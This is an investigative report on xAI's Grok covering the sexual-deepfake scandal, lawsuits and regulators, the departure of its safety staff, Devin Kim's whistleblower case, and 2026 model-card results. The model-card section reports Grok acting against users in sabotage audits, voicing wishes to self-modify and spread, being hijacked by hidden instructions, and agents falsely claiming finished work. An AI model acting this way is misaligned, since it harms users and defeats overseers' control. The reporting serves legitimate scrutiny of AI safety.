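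| Canada's privacy commissioner | Published findings on 11 June | Found that Grok had broken privacy law |
| Private claimants in the US and Britain | Sued between January and June | No judgment reported |
| City of Baltimore | Sued on 25 March | No judgment reported |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued on 23 November | Just begun |

The national blocks had the quickest effect. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after the company added safeguards or promised to remove particular tools, and each block lasted less than a month. None of the proceedings in the table had led to a reported fine.

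Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October it began deciding whether X had met its duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had also found that some users who hadn't verified their age could reach pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of its investigation to illegal content and X's handling of complaints.

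The European case is based on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their own services. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". If X had included Grok, it would have had to write down, before the December launch, what might happen when any user could edit any photo. The Commission said in January that the risks "seem to have materialised". More than ten months later it had not reached a decision, and Vergnolle wrote that the US administration was pressing Europe to enforce the act less strictly.

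The French investigation is criminal and much broader. It began with suspected manipulation of X's algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data, and later expanded to include Holocaust denial by Grok and the sexual images. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) describes the search of X's offices, in which Europol took part. Musk ignored a summons for 20 April. In May the prosecutor asked judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, X and xAI under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that if they failed to appear, judges could issue a warrant with the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

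In January, 35 attorneys general of U.S. states and territories wrote to xAI. According to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office, they asked the company to delete the images, act against the users who had made illegal ones, and let every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content. The December launch had not given users that choice.

Ashley St. Clair filed the first private lawsuit on 15 January. She is a writer who has a child with Musk, and Grok users had altered her pictures. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and the British member of parliament Jess Asato sued in June. In its *Complaint* (2026), the City of Baltimore relies on its consumer protection rules and seeks civil penalties and a court order.

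Virginia and Oregon, the first states to sue, also sued under consumer protection law. SpaceX had warned investors in October that Virginia might take action (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). The states argue that the company made an unsafe product and told people it was safe. The Virginia Attorney General's Office said in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that account holders "were misled by the company's false reassurances". X announced in January, for example, that it would prevent such edits, but users could still make them in the app. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and the profits the company made. SpaceX had already estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reported in June.

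### Too few people or a deliberate choice

According to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and three senior leaders responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. xAI was thus losing the people most likely to object when it opened image editing to everyone on X. Safety staff at X told the Post that they had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building models that detect abuse and threats to children, and one for a manager to deal with the police. These advertisements suggest that xAI had too few people doing this work.

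xAI's reports of child abuse may be another sign of thin staffing. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an automated French summary of a Wired article, relays an allegation that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the American centre for missing and exploited children, which could not act on 90% of them. If so, xAI was detecting a good deal of material but usually not giving the centre enough information to act on it. The allegation is unproven, and the cause could be poor software rather than a lack of staff.

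The evidence for a deliberate choice is stronger, and much of it dates from before the launch. xAI at first told staff on several teams to skip sexual material so that the model would not learn to produce it. In the spring of 2025, the company asked its data-labelling team to sign a waiver accepting that they would see sexual, violent and disturbing content. Recruiters asked applicants for the same work whether they were comfortable with explicit material. By the summer the rule had changed, and a person working on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. Musk, who was constantly at xAI's offices after leaving his government role in May, promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok.

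Safety teams at X also repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in writing, that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The Post based its account on more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, people familiar with Musk's thinking, and internal documents. Former employees may have grievances, and some spoke anonymously, but documents or more than one person support several of the findings. Neither Musk nor xAI answered the newspaper's detailed questions.

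Virginia alleged in its lawsuit that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", and that the company had removed standard protections to win users for a product that lagged behind its rivals. Both states drew heavily on press reports, so their accusations do not independently confirm what the Post found. Vergnolle's verdict that the guardrails "were removed, or never built" does not distinguish a decision to remove protections from a failure to build them, which may only mean that nobody had the time.

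How deliberate the result was depends on the type of image. xAI chose to allow sexual content. It advertised a "spicy" mode, and Musk said Grok would show upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. The company at least knowingly accepted the risk of sexualised images of real adults, because it gave everyone the tool despite warnings and months of public examples. The Post's reporting doesn't show that anyone at xAI wanted sexualised images of children. Those look more like a foreseeable result of combining a tool that would undress nearly anybody with filters that couldn't recognise new images.

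The timing of the repairs also suggests that short staffing was not the only cause. xAI restricted free use after 11 days and announced broader blocks after 16, with the staff it had in January. The blocks did not always work, which may reflect a shortage of engineers. But xAI made a policy decision to limit them to places where the images were illegal, and another to charge for the feature before blocking it. The publicity also brought Grok many new downloads, which gave the company a reason not to hurry.

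A larger safety team without authority would probably not have stopped the launch. The staff responsible for spotting the danger warned about it, and management went ahead anyway. The AI safety team also focused mainly on other harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so extra staff might never have worked on photo editing.

More safety staff could still have reduced the damage, even without the power to veto a release. They could have built a filter for new images of children, closed known workarounds within hours, and sent complete reports to the authorities. These steps might have considerably reduced the 23,000 images of children, since nobody at xAI had a business reason to defend them. They would have done much less about the rest of the 3 million images, because a filter strict enough to stop those would have blocked something xAI had decided to offer. To prevent those images, someone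 responsible for safety needed the power to delay the launch or keep real people's photos out of it.

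## What former staff say about the size and standing of the safety team

xAI had very few safety staff in 2025, and by several accounts they had little influence over what the company released. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who have left. Some of them spoke anonymously, and one is suing the company.

### How many people

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues, for a February 2026 Washington Post investigation, that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Devin Kim, an engineer on that team until xAI dismissed him, told the New York City Council in October 2026 that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training during his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

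The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Post did not name its two sources and Kim may have been one of them. The names in his lawsuit provide a rough check on the team's size. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight wrote that he joined the safety team full-time in July 2025 and that Alex Pan was another member. With Norman Mu, who led the team, that makes three people, or two before Kim arrived. The lawyers also mentioned other, unnamed members, so the true number may have been slightly higher.

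The Post's count covers the people responsible for preventing major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. It leaves out the senior staff in charge of product safety and of Grok's behaviour, the separate safety teams at X, the hundreds of "AI tutors" who labelled Grok's answers to improve them, and outside advisers such as Dan Hendrycks.

Some of these people reduced harm, since a tutor who marks a refusal as correct helps train Grok to refuse. But tutors don't decide which dangers to test for or whether a result is good enough. Adding the heads of product safety and model behaviour would bring the count to about five, plus an unknown number of people who worked under them.

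The safety team is better compared with xAI's technical staff than with its whole workforce, since technical staff build what the safety team has to check. Three out of 200 technical staff is 1.5%. The share would be 0.25% of a workforce of 1,200 and 0.1% of a workforce of 3,000, but the total depends on how many tutors it includes. Kim's lawyers described a company that grew from about 30 employees in April 2024 to thousands of workers, many of whom collected training data. Growth of that kind lowers the share even if no engineer stops working on safety.

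The Post reported that OpenAI and other rivals had "dozens" of people on similar teams, but did not give a figure for each company or explain which jobs it included. If "dozens" means at least 24, xAI's team was about a tenth of that size.

Part of the gap reflects the size of the companies. At xAI's rate of 1.5%, a developer with 2,000 technical employees would have 30 safety staff, so a rival with dozens of safety staff might not have been devoting a larger share of its technical employees to safety. For severe risks, though, the number of safety staff matters more than their share. Testing whether a model can help someone grow a virus takes about as much work at a small company as at a large one, and by July 2025 xAI was releasing models about as capable as its competitors'.

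The team produced a good deal. In a farewell post, Mu called it a "great privilege" to have led the team through xAI's first official Risk Management Framework, its first model cards and its first rounds of safety training. Two or three people therefore seem to have been responsible for a framework and four model cards dated within three months of each other, while also training Grok to refuse harmful requests. DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, quotes Mu's post but dates it to February 2026, about two months too late.

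That workload could well explain the mistakes in the cards. It also makes the team's better work, such as the framework's list of steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, more impressive.

### The departures

xAI lost most of the people known to have had safety responsibilities between September 2025 and February 2026.

| Person | Role | Left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin Kim | Engineer, on the safety team from July 2025 | 15 September 2025 | Ba told him the safety project was "not working out" |
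| Vincent Stark | Head of product safety | December 2025 | None |
| Norman Mu | Head of safety for post-training and reasoning | December 2025 | None |
| Alex Chen | Head of personality and model behaviour | December 2025 | None |
| Jimmy Ba | Co-founder who led research and safety | February 2026 | A wish to "recalibrate" |

Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* reports that Stark, Mu and Chen all announced their departures on X. The timing stands out because xAI opened image editing to everyone on X a few weeks later. The same article reports that Musk had been "really unhappy" about restrictions on content. That may have caused conflict, but it doesn't show that any of the three left because of it. People who want another job in the industry have good reason to leave quietly, and some may have had better offers.

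Kim's lawyers wrote that "most of the safety team left" after his dismissal. In a team of three, losing Kim and Mu alone would make that true and leave one person.

Ba announced his exit on 10 February 2026, eight days after SpaceX acquired xAI. According to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), he thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team". The Next Web (2026) wrote that he reportedly left amid tensions over demands to improve the models' performance. Those tensions have no obvious connection with safety.

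It is hard to tell whether safety at xAI suffered when Ba left, because Kim describes him as safety's chief opponent inside the company. But while he was there, Ba was responsible both for making Grok more capable and for making sure it was safe, and nobody of equal rank had the job of arguing for a test that threatened to delay a release.

Ba was one of at least 11 engineers and two co-founders who announced that week that they were leaving, TechCrunch reported in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (2026). Musk said the company had to part with some of them in a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution".

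*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quotes two unnamed former employees who spoke to the news site The Verge. One called safety "a dead org at xAI". The other said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in either the image model or the chatbot, and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* (Tangermann) also quotes the second person as saying that "you survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants" at xAI.

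"Zero safety" can't be literally true of Grok, which refused most openly harmful requests in xAI's own tests in the autumn of 2025. But a model still refuses such requests after the people who trained it to do so have left, so both sources may have been describing the organisation. After the December departures, "dead org" is a believable description of a team of two or three that had lost its leader.

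Neither source was neutral. They also complained that xAI was only copying its competitors, and at least one of them had left before the February wave. But their description of management's attitude is similar to the one in Kim's lawsuit, which was separate and came four months later. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* sets their account against Musk's, but both could be true, because a company reorganising for speed has little use for people whose job is sometimes to slow it down.

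### "Everyone's job"

Musk did not deny that the safety team had gone. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz paraphrases him as answering that "everyone's job is safety" and that safety teams are fake, powerless departments that companies keep to reassure outsiders. In the version on DEV Community, Musk added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team either. Mowshowitz took the reply as a sign that the situation at xAI was "quite bad".

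Part of Musk's criticism is fair. A safety department that can't delay anything may do little more than write documents, and X's own safety teams had warned in vain before the image scandal. But that is a reason to give the team more power, since abolishing it leaves the same decisions with the people who wanted to go ahead.

Shared responsibility can work well. In some car factories, any worker who sees a fault can stop the assembly line. This depends on workers being able to see the fault, having clear permission to stop the line, and having some confidence that they won't be fired for it. The factory still employs inspectors to find the faults that workers can't see.

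Engineers can introduce many of a language model's dangers without noticing. An engineer who trains Grok to follow long instructions more reliably may also make it better at guiding someone through a laboratory procedure, and would have no way of knowing without a test designed by specialists. Someone also has to run the test, read the results and object if they are bad. If that is everyone's job, each engineer can reasonably assume that a colleague has done it, particularly when a release is due.

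Rockets are a poor comparison for the same reason. A rocket with a serious defect may explode in front of its makers, who lose the rocket and must explain the failure to the customer and the agency that licenses launches. When Grok helps someone make a weapon or undress a stranger in a photo, the harm falls on people outside the company, and xAI may never hear of it. In 2025, no American regulator had to approve a chatbot before its release.

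SpaceX's safety record is also mixed where the harm doesn't threaten the product. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries among the company's workers, including amputations and one death, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) repeats those findings and adds that SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains its staff extensively. Workplace accidents are a different problem from harmful AI, but they suggest that reliable rockets don't prove good safety practice in general.

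xAI seems to have lacked the conditions that shared responsibility requires. The company had not named the "risk owners" in its framework. The unapproved change to Grok's instructions in February 2025 had shown that one employee could alter the product while nobody had a clear duty to check the alteration. People also need to feel safe objecting, and Kim says he lost his job for doing so.

xAI did not fully act on Musk's theory, since it advertised new safety jobs after the image scandal. Building models to detect abuse, as one of those jobs required, is useful, but much of that work is closer to moderating a social network than to testing whether Grok could help with a biological weapon. An advertisement also doesn't show that the company filled the post.

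It is unclear who has led safety at xAI since Ba left. Musk brought in staff from Starlink, the satellite internet business where xAI's new president, Michael Nicolls, had worked. None of the 2026 press accounts or Kim's court papers names a new head of safety. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who handles xAI's government relations, told the New York council in October that a "safety team" existed and could look into a particular image. She may have meant the staff who deal with abuse on X. Outsiders also don't know whether any successor to Ba or Mu can hold back a model.

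### Kim's account of his time at xAI

The most detailed account of how management treated safety staff is the complaint that Kim's lawyers filed on 9 June 2026 in Santa Clara County, California. It presents only Kim's side of the dispute, and Kim has an interest in the outcome. But it gives dates, places and names, and xAI and Ba could use emails or witnesses to contradict any that are wrong.

Kim had worked at Amazon and at Scale AI, a data company, where he led a project to produce data for training OpenAI's systems to detect harmful content. Before accepting a job at xAI, he asked to speak with Hendrycks and with Guodong Zhang, one of the founders, about the company's approach to safety. He started in April 2024, lived in the office for his first four months and reported directly to Musk.

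He started outside safety research, building Starfleet Academy, the platform on which staff collected training data and evaluated models. He later built Nebula, which researchers used to inspect how models behaved. After xAI promoted him in December 2024, he reported to Ba. Much of Grok's training ran on tools he had designed, which makes it harder to dismiss him as an outsider to the engineering work.

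Kim says that he raised his concerns repeatedly over the following nine months:

| Date | What Kim says he did |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Complained to Hendrycks and Ba, after the release of an image generator, that safety had too few resources |
| January 2025 | Warned that Grok could give usable help with bombs or biological weapons |
| June 2025 | Began a study with Hendrycks of Grok's political bias and its treatment of racial groups |
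| July 2025 | Proposed stronger tests for biological risk and training to refuse dangerous questions |
| August 2025 | Sent a written report on discrimination to xAI's legal department |
| 12 September 2025 | Gave Musk an update on the project |

Kim alleges that Ba answered such concerns with contempt. According to the complaint, Ba said that "AI safety is useless", and in autumn 2024 he said that "AI will kill us all anyway", so he wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Kim says that when he warned that Grok might help somebody produce anthrax, Ba indicated that this didn't concern him. He also says that Ba resisted adding safeguards to Grok 4 shortly before its release in July 2025.

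The July proposal is relevant to the earlier argument about whether xAI had tested Grok 4. Kim asked for stronger biological tests, implying that some already existed, as Hendrycks said publicly that month. But Kim then joined the safety team and helped it collect data on catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, which suggests the team was still gathering basic evidence about those risks after Grok 4 was on sale.

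Kim and xAI explain the MechaHitler posts somewhat differently. The company blamed old instructions that an update had brought back by mistake. Kim's lawyers wrote that xAI had given Grok clumsy instructions to counter a supposed bias, because Musk wanted it to reject whatever he considered "woke", and had not fixed the underlying model. Both accounts can be true, since xAI could have written the instructions for the reason Kim gives and later restored them by accident.

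Kim's main finding was that the latest Grok model systematically discriminated against some racial groups because of its training. The complaint doesn't identify the groups, describe the tests or give any scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect was. xAI's own figures support a concern about political bias, which was much higher in the card for Grok 4 Fast. The company dated that card four days after it dismissed Kim, one of the people who had been studying the problem, and it published no score for political bias in the next card. It may have had many reasons for leaving the score out.

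### The dismissal

Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. Kim says that on Monday evening Ba came to his desk, took him to an interview room and told him that the safety project was "not working out" and that they should go their separate ways. Kim called Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for the dismissal, and Ba had Kim end the call. A human resources employee then escorted Kim out of the building and took his laptop.

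Hendrycks called him later that night and said he had argued with Ba again, and that Ba had kept changing his reason for the decision. Kim wrote to Musk the same evening, asking to return so he could continue his safety work, and got no answer.

The timing favours Kim, since Ba dismissed him three days after his meeting with Musk and just before the presentation. The claim that Ba's reasons kept changing also favours Kim, if Hendrycks confirms it under oath. But timing alone doesn't settle the motive. "Not working out" could have been an honest opinion about the project's quality, and a manager who held that opinion might well end the project before it took up the whole leadership's time.

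The accusation is more serious because xAI had promised in its August framework to protect employees who report concerns. If Kim's account is right, the company fired a member of its tiny safety team for raising concerns less than four weeks after making that promise.

Kim also says that the company dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. A jury could accept that financial motive, which is unrelated to safety, and reject the rest of his claims. Kim may also have had a lot of money at stake, because SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public for the first time three days after his lawyers sued.

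### Musk's directives and the European tests

Kim does not blame Musk for the dismissal. His lawyers wrote that Musk "expected xAI to follow the law and implement appropriate safety testing", and that Ba ignored those directives. At the meeting on 12 September, Musk reportedly wondered aloud whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models. He told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric (a set of criteria for grading answers) and that Ba could not.

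The clearest example concerns Grok Code 1, the programming model that xAI released in August 2025 as Grok Code Fast 1. Kim alleges that Ba misrepresented aspects of the model to avoid testing required by European Union law, that Ba indicated he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly, and that Musk "ultimately had to intervene".

This is the most serious allegation in the complaint because it describes an attempt to mislead authorities, not just a lack of interest in safety. It is also one of the least detailed. Kim's lawyers don't say which rule applied, what Ba misrepresented or to whom, or whether xAI ran the tests after Musk stepped in. The date is plausible, since the EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose AI models had begun to apply that month. xAI also released the model in breach of its own limit on dishonesty, so someone there was willing to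 put the release ahead of a safety rule.

The rest of the evidence is less consistent with a responsible Musk and a disobedient deputy. The former employee who spoke to The Verge said Musk saw safety as censorship. Kim's own lawyers said the instructions behind the MechaHitler posts reflected Musk's wishes. If Musk learned in September 2025 that his head of safety couldn't name one test criterion, he left Ba in charge of safety for another five months.

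Kim reported directly to Musk in the early days and may sincerely believe that Musk was on his side. That account also helps Kim's case, because it explains why Ba would want to silence him before he spoke to the leadership, and it avoids a direct fight with the company's owner. Perhaps Musk did want safety tests but wanted rapid releases more. Staff would then have received both instructions and learned from experience that rapid releases took priority.

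### Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. The center announced the appointment about a week before Kim sued, according to Claims Journal. Hendrycks was advising xAI during the events. He joined the dismissal meeting by telephone and worked on the study of bias, which makes him the most important witness apart from Ba.

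Hendrycks now leads the organisation that employs Kim, which makes him a less independent witness than he would have been in 2025. The centre also campaigns on AI risk, so both men benefit professionally if the public concludes that an AI company ignored its safety staff. But Hendrycks publicly defended xAI in July 2025, when rival researchers accused it of testing nothing, so if he supports Kim in court, he will be testifying against a company he once vouched for.

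The appointment also suggests that Hendrycks, the person best placed to judge Kim's safety work, thought well of him. Hendrycks would have had little reason to bring in a colleague whose project had failed for lack of competence.

### Testimony in New York

Kim repeated parts of his story before the New York City Council on 16 October 2026. The council had called the main AI companies to a hearing on 5 October. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear, and the council subpoenaed Musk's company, as Stan (2026) reported in *'These firms owe it to the public'*. Musk's company did not attend. After the council threatened to go to the state's Supreme Court, the company sent Castillo Madrid to a second hearing, where she testified by video.

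Kim also made two claims that are not in his complaint. He said that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*) and that it had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable (Calibre800, 2026, *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS*, reporting from the hearing). The second claim fits the Post's report that xAI had looser rules on nudity by the summer of 2025. He gave no public example of the pressure, so the first claim rests on his word.

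Castillo Madrid testified that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters afterward that she believed Castillo Madrid was "lying even under oath", but offered no proof. Castillo Madrid, a government relations manager, might easily not have heard of one engineer's dismissal 13 months earlier. She is less likely to have missed a lawsuit that named her employer and drew wide press coverage in June, especially as Kim was testifying at the same hearing.

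Even if Castillo Madrid was truthful, her answer didn't help the company. It had weeks to prepare and knew the subject was AI safety, yet it sent a witness who could neither dispute Kim's account nor explain it. She could have corrected his figure of three safety staff by giving the team's current size, but press accounts of the hearing don't report that she did. Menin also said she had made a sexualised picture of herself with Grok within seconds. Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into "that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026).

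### Where the case stands

Kim is asking a jury for damages, including punitive damages, and for a declaration that xAI broke the law. His main claims rest on California's whistleblower protections. Under the rule his lawyers cite, he needs to have had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation of the law, but he doesn't have to prove that Grok ever helped anyone build a weapon. He could therefore win even if Grok's safeguards were adequate. The jury could also reject his claims despite poor safeguards, for example if it decides that Ba had other reasons for letting him go.

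Kim may have difficulty with the laws he relies on. One bans giving people information about weapons while knowing that they intend violence, and it isn't obvious how that applies to a company whose chatbot answers a stranger. Another, from California's code on government use of AI, sets out general principles on discrimination and misuse. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) suggests that the court will have to decide whether Kim's warnings were legally protected or were "workplace friction around a fast-moving product".

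xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to reporters when Kim sued, and Ba did not immediately answer an email about the allegations, according to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety*. Ba and Zhang, who were among those who received Kim's report on discrimination, had both left xAI by then. As of early December 2026, no court had evaluated Kim's claims, and no ruling, settlement or trial date had been made public.

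## New releases, new laws and outside ratings in 2026

xAI released five new versions of Grok between February and September 2026, after most of the people known to have worked on its safety had left. It still published model cards, but at least two came out late, and xAI changed what they covered. California and the European Union meanwhile made some of this reporting compulsory.

### When the cards appeared

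| Model | Released | Card dated | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | No card | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 (test version), 10 March 2026 (developers) | 7 April 2026 | At least 28 days |
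| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | Unclear if one exists | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | None |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Card exists, date unclear | Unclear |
| Grok 4.8 | Still in training on 10 November 2026 | – | – |

AI CERTS's *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push* is the source for the date on which developers got Grok 4.20. The card's delay is longer if counted from the February test version. xAI claims on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. If Grok 4.3 never had one, either the claim is wrong or xAI doesn't count that version as a frontier model.

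xAI launched Grok 4.5 mainly as a tool for coding and for work as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Within two days the newsletter writer handyai, in *Model Drop*, advised against using it for regulated work that requires a model card, "because there isn't one". Six days is a short wait beside the 42 for Grok 4, but businesses could connect Grok 4.5 to their own systems throughout that time.

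Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* mentions an official card that covers the model's capabilities and safeguards. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has belonged to SpaceX since August 2026 and helps train Grok.

### What xAI tested

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers more kinds of behaviour than its cards from 2025. For the first time it includes an automated audit, in which another AI model puts Grok into invented situations and checks whether it misbehaves. In the scenarios that tested for sabotage, Grok 4.20 acted against the user 14% of the time, down from 22% for Grok 4.1. It did so when it had wide powers and saw evidence of serious harm, such as a plan to flood a village. xAI also asked what Grok would do without any duties or constraints. It answered that it would like to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, spread and explore the universe. Few companies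 would enjoy printing that, and xAI deserves credit for doing so.

Grok 4.20 did much worse than Grok 4 when tested as an agent. It carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, compared with 14% for Grok 4. Instructions hidden in the material it was reading hijacked it in 33% of attempts, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI included Grok 4's scores in every table of results except the one showing these figures. It wrote under that table that its safety training could "greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system". A change in how xAI ran the tests might explain part of the difference, but xAI did not mention one.

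A more likely cause is that xAI had trained the model to follow instructions more closely. xAI thought this might explain why dishonesty on MASK fell from 43% to 27%. It also attributed to this change a rise in Grok's cooperation with misuse encouraged by the system prompt, from 20% for Grok 4.1 to 32%. A model that follows instructions more reliably will also follow a dishonest developer's instructions more reliably, unless its refusals improve at the same rate.

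The card also has an error that understates a risk. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than people on difficult genetic cloning problems, but the card's table gives 67% for Grok and 60% for people. xAI also let outside evaluators test an early version for weak refusals and deception, but did not name them or publish their findings.

To teach refusals, xAI used examples in which the model reasons about the safety policy before it answers. It credited the idea to a 2024 paper on what OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. Boaz Barak, who criticized xAI in July 2025, co-wrote the paper.

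By July xAI had shifted the focus of its model cards to capabilities. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its primary purpose is "to detail the capabilities" of the model, and it puts the results on coding and office work first. It omits the audit, AgentHarm and the hijacking test, as does the card for Grok 4.6. xAI thus stopped publishing results from the agent tests on which Grok 4.20 had done badly, just as it began to sell Grok mainly as an agent.

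Some of the new tests were useful, including one that checks whether a coding agent claims to have done work it never did, a common and serious fault. Grok 4.5 scored 84% for honesty on that test, ahead of 65% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 59% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On xAI's measure of political bias, Grok 4.5 had a rate of 20.4%. But xAI left both tests out of the next card, so outsiders can't compare the two cards on either measure.

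xAI's comparisons with rivals also need care. On CyberGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, the Grok 4.5 card gives 80.4% for Grok and 0.0% for Opus 4.8. xAI had tested Grok without its safeguards, while Anthropic's model had refused every task, as a footnote explains. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company took its rivals' scores without safeguards from their own reports where it could. Opus 4.8 then had 78.1%, Grok 4.5 had 79.0% and GPT-5.5 was ahead of both with 81.8%.

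HackerBench, which xAI built, measures how often a model helps with harmful hacking requests when its safeguards are on. Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of them, GPT-5.5 with 25.0% and Opus 4.8 with 22.8%. Oddly, Opus refused every request on the other hacking test. The HackerBench result may still be correct, but the difference shows how much scores depend on the choice of requests, and xAI chose the ones in HackerBench. Deutscher reported that xAI claimed records for Grok 4.7 on two tests, one of them HackerBench, so the same caution applies to that claim.

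The table shows the main safety results that appear in both summer cards. Lower is safer except in the two rows on refusals.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Harmful requests answered after a jailbreak | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Failures on self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |
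| Dishonesty (revised MASK) | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 65.5% | 67.4% |

These are good results for refusals. In its 2025 framework, xAI promised that Grok would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. If the questions in these tests resemble the private set used to measure that limit, both models stayed within it. But Grok got worse on StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests, where the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

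The dishonesty rates are low in large part because xAI changed its scoring and no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, because critics had complained that MASK counts obedience in a role as deceit. But it makes the old limit of 50% almost impossible to exceed, and xAI described the Grok 4.5 result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

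Five days after it released Grok 4.6, xAI corrected the model card's results for HackerBench, MASK, self-harm and a test of legal work. Customers who read the card before then saw some wrong safety figures. xAI did list the corrections on the first page, whereas in August 2025 it had deleted a paragraph about the UK AI Security Institute without announcing the change.

xAI also gave unnamed outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without restrictions, and wrote that they had confirmed its own findings on hacking. It did not publish their reports.

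The Grok 4.6 card describes an experiment in which an early version of the model spent five hours trying to speed up the software that runs it. The model worked through 297 possible changes and submitted seven sets of them, three of which xAI put into use. The gains were small, between 1.5% and 3.1%. xAI published no sabotage audit for Grok 4.6 like the one for Grok 4.20, although a model that rewrites the system it runs on is a good candidate for one.

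### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Before then, xAI could miss a deadline or break its own framework without breaking any American law on AI safety reports. The act's full duties apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million.

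| Subject | What the law requires | What xAI has done publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one, follow it and review it every year | Published one in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026 |
| New frontier models | Publish a report by the day of release, summarising the tests for catastrophic risk and the part outsiders played | Dated its cards for Grok 4.20 and 4.5 after release, and the card for 4.6 on the day |
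| Serious incidents | Report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Unknown, because the reports are confidential |
| Whistleblowers | Don't retaliate, and offer an anonymous way to report dangers | Promises anonymous reporting in its framework |

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. xAI's revenue in 2025 was about $3.2 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals less than three hours of sales. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit are probably stronger deterrents than the penalty.

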